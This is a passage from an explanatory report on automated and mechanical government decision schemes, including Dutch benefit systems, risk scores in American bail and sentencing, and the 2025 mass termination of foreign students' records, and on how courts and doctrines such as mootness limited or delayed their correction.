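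In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers and officials. It also criticised the administrative courts and parliament, which had passed the law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021, two months before an election that returned him to office. Officials estimated at the time that about 26,000 parents had been affected.

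The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Individual assessments for parents with larger losses have slowed compensation, as they have in Australia. In 2025 the government was aiming to finish in 2027, which would leave some families waiting throughout 2026.

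### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was unfolding, a Dutch court stopped a different risk system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI let government bodies pool data on work, benefits, taxes, debts, housing and other matters, and search it for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The system produced risk reports on individuals, and officials then decided whether to investigate them.

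Human rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government had refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model, so the judges could not check whether the system discriminated or whether its intrusions on privacy were justified. People did not automatically learn that SyRI had flagged them, which made it hard to object. The judges left open whether SyRI fell under the European rules on automated decisions, because the law violated Article 8 either way.

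The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The groups had not needed to show that SyRI had falsely accused anyone, whereas the plaintiffs in *Cahoo* lost their case against the two officials over the details of when each plaintiff had received notice and lost money. The ruling applied only to the SyRI law, and the tax authority kept using its own model for several more months.

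## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Michigan's software accused people of fraud, and the accusation stood unless somebody stopped it. American criminal courts use software to score defendants, but normally nothing happens until a judge decides. After an arrest, a judge chooses whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return or demand cash bail, a deposit that the defendant forfeits by missing court. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that scores also inform sentencing in 28 states and parts of at least seven more.

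In most of the courts that researchers have studied, judges who were given risk scores went on deciding much as before. They did so even though scores cost very little per case, judges are busy, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

### How a score works

A risk score is the sum of points given for facts about a person. Its designers use the records of past defendants to find which facts were linked to a later arrest or a missed court date, and they give more points to the facts with the stronger link. The total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on, where each x records a fact and each w is its weight.

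Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in bail decisions, and its weights are public. Its nine factors are the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and the defendant's record. They produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to an imaginary defendant.

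| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | Not counted | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One misdemeanour conviction, no jail sentence | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

At 23, the same person would have five points on the scale for predicting a new arrest, which converts to a score of 4. The pending charge adds three points, although nobody has proved it, while a past felony conviction adds only one. A missed court date counts the same whether the person fled the state or forgot the date.

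According to Stanford Law School (2019), the weights come from a logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome. The designers rounded the weights to make scoring easier. Anyone could do the sum on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) forbids this and requires software, to avoid human error.

The result describes a group. If police rearrested 40 of every 100 past defendants who scored 5 (an invented figure), the score would put the 21-year-old's risk at 40%, but it would not show whether this defendant would be rearrested.

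Choosing the cut-off between "low" and "high" risk is also a policy decision. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so officials put the cut-off where a quarter of defendants fell below it. "Low-risk" there meant being in the safest quarter, however dangerous that quarter was. With the PSA, each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation.

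The predictions are better than chance, but not by a wide margin. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six bail tools that reported values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that when a random defendant who went on to offend or miss court is paired with a random defendant who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score in about two pairs out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

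### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Some scoring methods are trade secrets. COMPAS, made by a company now called equivant, uses 137 questions on topics including criminal history, work, social life, drug use and beliefs, according to CloudNine, a legal technology firm. Equivant discloses little about how it weighs the answers. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method think it is close to a weighted sum like the PSA's, and Stevenson and Doleac note that tools with only two inputs have matched its accuracy. The secret formula may therefore be fairly simple, but a defendant still cannot check it.

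Eric Loomis challenged COMPAS in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with COMPAS charts that rated him high-risk on all three measures. The report cautioned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge cited them anyway when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years.

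Loomis argued that this denied him due process in three ways:

- he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula;
- a score based on groups deprived him of an individual sentence;
- COMPAS took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The court took the argument about individual sentencing more seriously. It held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's judge had done so, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

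The justices also required a written warning in every background report that contains a COMPAS score. It must tell the judge that:

- the company keeps its weights and calculations secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
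- its makers developed it to help prison and probation officials after sentencing.

A 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review argued that such warnings would do little because they list criticisms without indicating how serious each one is, most judges cannot evaluate the software, and judges face pressure to use it. The case supports this view, since Loomis's judge relied on the score for a purpose that the caution in front of him ruled out. The requirement to give independent reasons is probably the stronger protection, because a higher court can check whether the judge gave any. But a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence.

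### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in June 2011. Its judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they had a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change, using records of more than a million criminal cases.

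The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail rose only from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. This increase was smaller probably because many people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points. The median judge granted release without cash to 37% of these defendants and departed from the recommendation for the rest. By early 2016 more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

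The same law also changed drug penalties, so a before-and-after comparison may not isolate the effect of the scores. Albright found a cleaner test in Kentucky's records from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions judges saw stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. Bail decisions changed with the recommendations, so judges were responding to the advice itself as well as to the information about risk.

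Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia began using statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison but the defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box recommended a lighter punishment, such as probation. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so any difference in their sentences should be due to the recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

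Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the change. They found no overall change in incarceration or sentence length, and no solid evidence of less reoffending. Judges apparently treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, so harsher treatment of one group offset the leniency toward the other. The revised article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

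Virginia judges followed the recommendation for a lighter punishment in only 44% of cases. The rate was between 45% and 50% in the early years and fell to between 35% and 40% later. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and mostly too small to detect after that. One judge, asked about the scores, said, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges could depart from the score without any extra effort. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only widened the permitted range, so both jail and probation were within it.

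Judges sometimes departed from the score out of mercy. Virginia's score added 13 points for being under 30 and only nine for five or more previous terms in jail or prison, because young people reoffend more often. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they spared defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score. The score still widened the gap in incarceration between young and older defendants by four percentage points, but it would have widened it by 15 if judges had always followed it. Discretion also worked against black defendants in the high-risk group, whom judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare than white defendants with similar scores.

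Randomised trials give stronger evidence of what a score adds. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers provided the PSA in some cases and withheld it in others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Judges who saw it followed the recommendation 70% of the time. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, across 1,891 cases, the score made no significant difference to how often judges misjudged who would reoffend.

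*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 first arrests. The score made judges somewhat more lenient. They released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they had a score, compared with 18.3% when they had none. But they still rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release. In cases where it recommended release, judges demanded cash 72% of the time after seeing the recommendation and about 80% of the time without seeing it.

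The Utah courts had already dispensed with a hearing for these decisions, so the PSA could not displace one at this stage. A judge logged into a website and read the charges, any criminal history that turned up in a search, and a paragraph or two by the arresting officer. With or without the PSA, neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything, though a later hearing might change the bail.

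Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and find no evidence that judges rely on them too heavily. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that scores simply replace judgment. A likely reason is that a score saves a judge little work. The judge still has to decide each case, whereas Michigan's software did the investigator's whole job.

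Ignoring a risk score can harm defendants or the public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In a simulation, following an algorithm cut either crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Virginia's experience suggests that such simulations overstate the benefits, because they assume that judges will jail young defendants. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, because they gave weight to violent charges and aggravating facts. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though an address is a poor predictor of behavior before trial.

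Judges' individual decisions can also violate due process. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from their own staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash bail system was unconstitutional because the decisions were arbitrary in practice, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review.

### Release without a judge

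Kentucky later used scores in a way that did save judges' time. Under its administrative release programme, which went statewide in 2017, court staff free many people arrested for nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours without a judge's review if their scores are low enough. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson (2018) see this kind of first screening as a good use of scores but warn that the scores reflect race and class biases in the underlying records.

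This is a fairly plain case of crowding out, because a cheap rule took over decisions that judges used to make. But the old procedure was often just a short phone call between a judge and a court officer, without the defendant. More importantly, the rule can only help the people it applies to. Due process protects people from losing their liberty, so nobody needs a hearing before the government releases them. Those who do not qualify for release under the rule still get a judge's decision.

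The errors harm other people, such as the victim of a crime that a released defendant commits. Some are easy to correct, since a judge can order the arrest of someone who misses court. A subtler danger is that judges may come to see everyone the programme does not select for release as a bad risk, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when a tick was missing.

A 2018 California law would have abolished cash bail and had court staff sort most people facing serious charges by risk. Staff would have released people at low risk, while those at high risk would have stayed in jail until they saw a judge, who could have held them without bail. Bail companies, which the law would have put out of business, forced a referendum, Proposition 25, and about 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the algorithms and feared that judges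 would detain more people. Because the law had such different opponents, the vote is weak evidence of what Californians thought about risk scores.

The system that survived was also mechanical. California's counties publish bail schedules, which set a bail amount for each offence, and a suspect who can pay it may leave jail without seeing a judge. This rule took little effort to apply long before anyone automated it, and it favours suspects with money, whether or not they are dangerous.

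### How plea bargains displaced trials

Bail also affects whether a defendant goes to trial, because someone in jail may get home sooner by pleading guilty. Few defendants go to trial. In the early 2000s, about 2% of Virginia's felony convictions came from juries, roughly 10% from judges sitting alone, and the rest from guilty pleas. Of the nearly 72,000 federal defendants whose cases ended in fiscal year 2022, 2.3% went to trial, 89.5% pleaded guilty, and the others had their cases dismissed.

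In a plea bargain, the defendant gives up the trial in return for fewer charges or a lighter sentence. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of being convicted at trial and would serve ten years if convicted. The expected sentence at trial is therefore three years, so an offer of two years is attractive even to an innocent person. The prosecutor avoids the work of a trial and the risk of an acquittal. Even without software, this cheaper procedure has replaced the jury trial in nearly every case, although the Constitution still guarantees one.

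Plea bargains seem to have displaced some risk scores too. Only about 70% of Virginia defendants who appeared eligible for a score received one. Part of that gap comes from imperfect data, but officials told Stevenson and Doleac that staff were less likely to calculate a score when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence.

The legal historian John Langbein argued in *Torture and Plea Bargaining* (1978) that trial safeguards led to the rise of plea bargaining. In early eighteenth-century London, a court could hear a dozen or more felony cases in a day because trials were short and usually had no lawyers. Over the next two centuries, lawyers, rules of evidence and elaborate jury selection made trials fairer but far too slow to use routinely, so prosecutors and judges came to rely on plea bargains.

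Langbein compared plea bargaining with the law of medieval Europe, where judges could convict someone of a serious crime only on the word of two eyewitnesses or a confession. The rule was meant to protect the innocent, but it made many guilty people impossible to convict, so courts began to torture suspects into confessing. He argued that when a legal system makes proof too difficult and will not lower the standard, it pressures the accused to waive proof, though he did not claim that a plea offer is as cruel as torture.

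Expensive trials only partly explain plea bargaining. George Fisher's *Plea Bargaining's Triumph* (2003) traces bargaining in Massachusetts to the early nineteenth century, when trials were still fairly quick, and gives more weight to prosecutors' power over charges. Expensive trials made bargaining worthwhile, but prosecutors also needed something to offer. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, and both suggest that adding steps to a hearing can backfire if officials are free to avoid it.

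Langbein's remedy was a trial simple enough for courts to give everyone. He admired West Germany, where judges did more of the questioning and serious cases went to trial without bargaining. Simpler trials may have slowed the move to bargaining there, but German courts later developed negotiated confessions of their own, and parliament passed a law to regulate them in 2009.

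## The 2025 database check that ended foreign students' status in the United States

In spring 2025, U.S. immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through a crime database and ended the status records of thousands whose names came up. Many of these students had no conviction. A judge who receives a risk score, by contrast, still has to decide the defendant's case.

### The record behind a student's status

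Most foreign students at American universities have F-1 visas. The visa lets a student enter the country, and F-1 status lets the student stay. The two are separate, as the federal ruling *Ozturk v. Hyde* (2025) explains, so a student whose visa expires can keep studying. Status generally lasts as long as the student follows the rules and either studies full-time or does permitted practical training afterwards. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule that would have capped most stays at four years, but a judge struck it down in November (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

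The government tracks these students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database run by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS. Universities report each student's enrolment, field of study, graduation date and any disciplinary action that followed a criminal conviction. The State Department's manual calls SEVIS the "definitive record" of status. According to the DHS website, a student whose record ICE terminates for a violation loses permission to work and must either leave the country at once or apply for reinstatement.

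The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling, sets out the ordinary grounds for ending F-1 status. Students can lose it through their own conduct, for example by working without permission, lying to DHS, or being convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. DHS can also end it in three other situations:

- it revokes a waiver that it had granted the student;
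- a member of Congress introduces a bill to make the student a permanent resident;
- it publishes a notice in the Federal Register that cites national security, diplomatic or public safety reasons.

Neither an arrest nor the loss of a visa is a ground for ending status. Under the rules described in *Doe No. 1 v. Noem*, a student whose visa the State Department has revoked may finish their course of study. If the government wants the student to leave sooner, it has to go to an immigration judge, and the student can contest the revocation there. The SEVIS record stays active until the judge issues a final removal order. Even students who have broken the rules can ask for reinstatement, usually within five months, according to *Roe v. Noem* (2025).

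ICE had rarely terminated records on its own initiative. A government witness in Bushireddy's case testified that it did so about six times in 2024. These terminations usually followed an emergency, such as a call from a school about a student who had guns or had threatened to kill a teacher.

### From 1.3 million names to a few thousand

DHS staff called the 2025 project the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative", though nobody had set it out in writing. Most of what is known about it comes from Andre Watson, a senior DHS official whom Judge Ana Reyes questioned on April 29, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records his account. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, dates the start to mid-March. The check went as follows:

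1. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names in batches through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's crime index. Watson estimated that this took two to three weeks.
2. The search produced more than 16,000 matches. Staff cut these to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400, mainly by removing people who merely resembled a student on paper.
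3. At the end of each day, staff sent the State Department spreadsheets of the names they had finished.
4. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. It also returned the names of students whose visas had already expired.
5. ICE changed the students' SEVIS records to "terminated".

Published counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
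|---|---|
| Just over 6,400 | Names that DHS sent to the State Department |
| About 5,500 | Records that ICE terminated on its own initiative between January and early May 2025, by a government witness's estimate |
| About 4,700 | Records that ICE terminated in April 2025, by a press count |
| More than 3,000 | Valid visas that the State Department revoked |

The press count comes from Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas Illustrates the Lawlessness of His Immigration*. It is probably lower than the witness's estimate because ICE had started terminating records in late March. The estimate of 5,500 is the better total, though it may include a few terminations unrelated to the initiative.

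That leaves roughly 900 people whose names DHS sent to the State Department but whose records ICE apparently did not terminate. Officials may have reviewed their cases and decided not to terminate their records, or the students may have already graduated or left. AIP could not establish whether a review prevented any terminations.

### What a match proves

NCIC includes people who were arrested but never charged, people whose cases were dismissed, crime victims and missing persons. A match therefore shows only that the police once had a reason to record somebody's name. Watson agreed with Reyes that a name in the index does not mean the person committed a crime.

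The matching was fairly accurate. When the government rechecked the matches, it found 23 students it had confused with someone else, or about 0.4% of the 6,400. Most of the wrongful terminations happened because the government treated a correct match as proof that a student had violated their status.

Akshar Patel, an Indian student in Texas, had a reckless driving citation for speeding. The file the government gave the court recorded the case as dismissed, and Patel had already disclosed the citation to government agencies at least twice. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy came from India in 2022 for a master's degree in computer science. Police arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and prosecutors dropped the misdemeanour charge that August after she completed a course and community service. Her entry in the index included the word "DISMISSED".

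ICE terminated Bushireddy's record on April 4, 2025, and her university told her the next day. The letter gave the reason as "otherwise failing to maintain status" and said that a records check had identified her "and/or" that she had lost her visa. It did not say which had happened or which criminal record ICE meant. She had no chance to reply before the termination. One of Patel's lawyers, who represented about 125 affected students, told Reyes that none had received advance notice.

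### Whether anyone reviewed the cases

Watson testified that his staff did "a case-by-case review" and sorted the matches by the charge and its outcome. Judge Jeffrey White, who heard the main group of California cases, found that the only individual check was whether the person in the crime index was the same person listed in SEVIS. He also wrote that the State Department took "approximately fifteen minutes" to decide that ICE should terminate every record on the lists.

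The emails about Patel's group suggest a slightly different account, in which the State Department took almost a day to respond and DHS then made the fifteen-minute decision. Watson sent the State Department 735 names at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. The department answered at 3:35 p.m. the next day with two lists. It asked DHS to terminate the records of students without a valid visa and asked in what order it should revoke the visas of the others. At 3:50 p.m. a DHS division chief replied with an instruction to terminate everyone's records. DHS had taken the equivalent of 1.2 seconds per student, and its instruction went further than the State Department had asked.

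Watson and White may both be partly right. Cutting 16,000 matches to 6,400 took work, and staff could have noted each charge and outcome on a spreadsheet without anyone using that information. Bushireddy's entry is good evidence that nobody used it, because a person comparing her entry with the regulation would have seen at once that she had no conviction. ICE terminated Manoj Mashatti's record over a 2022 drink-driving arrest, and the government told the court that it had not known the outcome of the charge when it made the match.

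### The lawsuits and the restored records

Students across the country sued in April 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*, Judge White issued an emergency order on April 17, one day after the student in the lead case requested it. Judges elsewhere issued similar orders. On April 25, the government's lawyers told White that ICE had begun to restore the records, and agencies often reverse a challenged action like this when they hope to end a lawsuit.

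The next day, ICE issued a new policy that allowed it to terminate a student's record once the State Department had revoked the student's visa with immediate effect, which the existing rules did not permit. The policy also allowed termination on "objective evidence" that a student was breaking the terms of their status "for any reason", but did not specify whether an arrest would count. In May the government made the restorations retroactive but said it could not delete the terminations from the system's history.

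White was not satisfied, and on May 22 he issued a nationwide preliminary injunction that barred the government from arresting the students over the terminations or reversing the restorations while the cases continued. In August he allowed arrests based on new information but kept the order nationwide. The government's appeal ended in February 2026, according to the docket in the Clearinghouse's *W.B. v. Noem*.

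In Washington, by contrast, restoring the records helped the government at first. According to Chen's case summary, *Bushireddy v. Lyons* (2025), the judge refused Bushireddy a further injunction that May because she was no longer in immediate danger of harm. The government then asked the court to dismiss her case as moot, meaning nothing was left to decide. It also had two arguments against judges hearing such cases at all.

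The government argued that students who object to a government record should use the Privacy Act. But that law lets only citizens, permanent residents and nationals of certain designated countries sue. India is not one of them, so Bushireddy and Mashatti would have had no remedy. The government also argued that a terminated record is only a "red flag" that prompts the university to check on the student, who remains in the country lawfully. Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered this argument in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026) with "Horsefeathers!" The DHS website told students with terminated records to leave immediately, and immigration officials had cited a terminated record as a reason to deny somebody a work visa. Reyes pointed out to Watson that a letter to the universities would have been enough to raise a red flag.

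The students won their main victories under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law.

| Case | Outcome | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Trump*, May 2025 | Nationwide preliminary injunction | The terminations were probably arbitrary and contrary to DHS's own regulation |
| *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, March 2026 | Final judgment for the student | Arbitrary, because a dismissed shoplifting charge is not a ground for ending status |
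| *Presidents' Alliance*, March 2026 | The case may continue | Judges can review a policy of mass visa revocation; no ruling yet on whether it was lawful |
| *Mashatti v. Lyons*, July 2026 | Final judgment for the student | Arbitrary, because ICE relied on a factor that Congress had not intended |

Patel won on the same ground in February 2026, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student's status*. A researcher in South Dakota also won on that ground in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). In July, a court in Oakland refused to dismiss another challenge to the initiative, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026).

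Bushireddy and Mashatti also argued that the government had denied them due process. Neither judge decided that claim, because the regulation was enough to settle each case. The rulings therefore establish that ICE used a reason the regulation forbids, but not that it owed the students notice or a hearing. If DHS rewrote the regulation to make an arrest a ground for termination, students would need the due process argument, and they could not rely on these rulings to win it.

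### The visas that stayed revoked

ICE restored the students' records, but the State Department did not restore their visas. A student with status but no visa can stay and study, but one who leaves the country needs a new visa to return, from the same department that revoked the old one. Courts do not normally review individual visa decisions. In September 2025, White declined to expand his injunction to cover the visas, according to the Clearinghouse's *Chen v. Noem*.

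The *Presidents' Alliance* case, brought by an association of university leaders, may offer a way around this obstacle. Judge Patti Saris reasoned that the bar on review protects decisions about individual visas, but the association challenged a general policy of revoking visas because of NCIC matches. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) quotes a DHS spokesperson's reply that studying in the United States is "a privilege, not a right". Even if that is true of getting a visa, it does not explain why DHS could ignore its own regulation on status.

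If Saris's reasoning survives, the revocations would be open to a lawsuit because they were made without individual review, which is also why they were so quick. The State Department has meanwhile continued to revoke visas. According to AIP, it reported 8,000 student revocations for 2025, most of them after encounters with the police. As of March 2026, ICE had not resumed the mass termination of records.

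### An old tool and a new instruction

The check used no AI. The FBI opened NCIC in 1967, and Watson said the batch searches relied on capabilities his division already had. The division routinely compared databases to find people who had overstayed their visas, but in more than four years in his job, he had not seen a check of students on this scale.

The check took twenty people three weeks of full-time work. That is 2,400 hours, or about 26 minutes for each of the 5,500 terminated records, not counting work by contractors and the State Department. Taking each student before an immigration judge would have taken far more time. This is a case of crowding out, because the law still provided for removal hearings but ICE bypassed them. The check also shifted the burden to students, who had to hire lawyers to show that they had done nothing to lose their status.

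The search would have been about as easy to run in 2024, when ICE terminated six records, but the instructions changed in 2025. Watson said that his staff acted on orders from the department's leadership, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who decided Bushireddy's case, traced the initiative to President Trump's January 2025 executive order on combating antisemitism. A dismissed shoplifting charge has no obvious connection to antisemitism, which suggests that officials wanted many foreign students to lose their status and used the list they could produce fastest. Without the database, officials could still have targeted students, but they would have needed another way to choose them and probably could not have reached thousands within a few weeks.

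## What stopped each scheme and how long it took

A scheme's correction lag is the time between its first harmful use and the ruling or decision that ended it. The government began restoring foreign students' records about a month after it started terminating them, while Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt.

| Case | People affected | Correction lag | Trigger | Legal ground | Remedy |
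|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | 4 years 4 months | Two test cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | Averaging had no basis in the statute | Refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 49,910 accused | 22 months | Staff warned the director | Federal rules did not allow automated fraud findings | Refunds, and $20 million for about 3,200 people |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Roughly 40,000 recognised victims | More than 6 years | The highest court for benefits reversed itself | The statute allowed proportional recovery | At least €30,000 each |
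| Student records | About 5,500 | About a month | Lawsuits and emergency orders | ICE used a ground its rules did not contain | Records restored, visas still revoked |
| Al-Aulaqi cases | Three Americans killed | No correction | Two lawsuits, both dismissed | No standing, then no right to damages | None |
| Minab school strike | At least 156 killed | No ruling after nine months | Internal investigation, unpublished | None so far | Tighter procedures |
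| Boat strikes | At least 248 killed | Still running after 15 months | None | Lawsuits by survivors and relatives | None |

The table omits SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, because its challengers won without showing that it had harmed anyone, so there is no date from which to measure the lag. It also omits COMPAS because Wisconsin's judges are still allowed to use it.

### Why students waited weeks and debtors waited years

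The students found out quickly, and many could turn to a university and a lawyer. ICE terminated the record of Priya Saxena, a student in South Dakota, on April 4, 2025. She sued on April 17 and got a restraining order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Saxena v. Noem*. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who mostly did not know one another. The average demand was about A$4,070, probably less than a Federal Court case would have cost.

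The kind of harm also affected how quickly judges acted. To get an emergency order, a plaintiff generally has to show that they face harm a later payment can't repair. Judge White found that even backdated restorations could not undo the disruption to the students' education and jobs, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. A government can refund a wrongful debt with interest, so a judge has less reason to hurry, even if the debtor can't pay the rent in the meantime. Restoring a database record is also easy, which made it simple for a judge to order.

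Michigan is a partial exception. Its claimants were no better organised than Australia's, but the automated findings stopped in less than half the time because the agency's director acted on a warning from her staff. Australian officials received clearer warnings, the first of them before the scheme began, but continued with it anyway. Poverty and isolation among the people a scheme harms therefore prolong it mainly when ending it depends on them.

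Repairing the damage from a scheme takes much longer than stopping it. In Michigan, a judge gave final approval to the settlement more than eight years after the automated findings ended.

A court cannot undo a killing, and no court has ordered a remedy in any of the three lethal cases in the table.

### How an agency can lose cases and keep its scheme

By the end of May 2017, Australian tribunal members had rejected income averaging about 29 times. Cancelling the debts in all 29 cases in full would have cost the government roughly A$118,000, based on the scheme's average debt. A binding ruling against averaging would have endangered claims that eventually reached A$1.763 billion. It was therefore cheaper for the department to accept each tribunal loss, and to reduce the debt to zero when somebody went to court.

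In the United States, mootness law can reward this tactic. Federal courts may decide only live disputes, so if an agency gives the plaintiff everything the lawsuit asked for, the case is usually moot and the judge must dismiss it. The plaintiff gets what they sued for, but there is no ruling for anyone else to use. *Mooting Unilateral Mootness*, published by the Michigan Law Review, describes defendants who give in once they see they will lose, and so avoid an unfavourable precedent.

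An exception called voluntary cessation limits the tactic. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct during a lawsuit must prove that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the list if he informed on others in his religious community. He sued, partly because the government had given him no meaningful notice or proper way to object.

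The government removed Fikre from the list in May 2016, and a trial judge twice dismissed his case as moot. The government had declared that it would not relist him based on what it then knew. In March 2024 the justices unanimously held that this declaration did not make the case moot, because the government might still relist him if he did the same things again. They also held that the government bears the same burden of proving mootness as a private defendant. By then almost eight years had passed since his removal, and Fikre had won only the right to continue his case.

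Lower courts have often been more trusting. In *Bringing Cases Back to Life*, Moser (2025) argues that appeals courts have for years wrongly applied a weaker test to governments. *The Point Isn't Moot* (2019) made the same complaint in the Yale Law Journal.

The student cases produced opposite results on consecutive days. On May 14, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused Bushireddy a further injunction, relying on sworn assurances that ICE had restored her record without a gap and would not terminate it again without new information. The next day, the judge in South Dakota granted Saxena an injunction even though ICE had restored her record too. In January 2026 that judge also refused to dismiss the case as moot, because the government had not explained why another termination should not be expected. Bushireddy eventually won, but she went without the court's protection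 in the meantime because ICE had restored her record.

The voluntary cessation doctrine helps only plaintiffs who might face the same harm again. If the agency has permanently cancelled someone's old debt, that person may be unable to show such a risk, even if thousands of others still owe money under the same rule.

A class action lets a few people sue for everyone in their position, but a defendant can escape one by settling early with the named plaintiffs, as *The Strategic Mootness Gap* (Lupo, 2026) explains. A class has no legal existence of its own until a judge certifies it. After that, the group's claims survive even if the lead plaintiff's claim ends. Before certification, they usually survive only if the dispute is by nature too short-lived for any plaintiff to keep it going, as with conditions in pretrial detention. The Supreme Court has signalled that this exception does not cover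 a case that a defendant ended on purpose.

Lupo's example is based on a real case in which couples waited almost two years for decisions on family visas. They sued over the delays, and within weeks the government approved their applications and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Lupo proposes a new exception for such "picking off". It would need careful limits, because the couples got the visas they wanted and an agency should be free to correct its mistakes promptly. The Supreme Court moved in this direction in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), when it confirmed that judges may protect a proposed class before certifying it. The government's promise to treat the named plaintiffs differently did not defeat the case.

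### Ways to challenge a whole scheme

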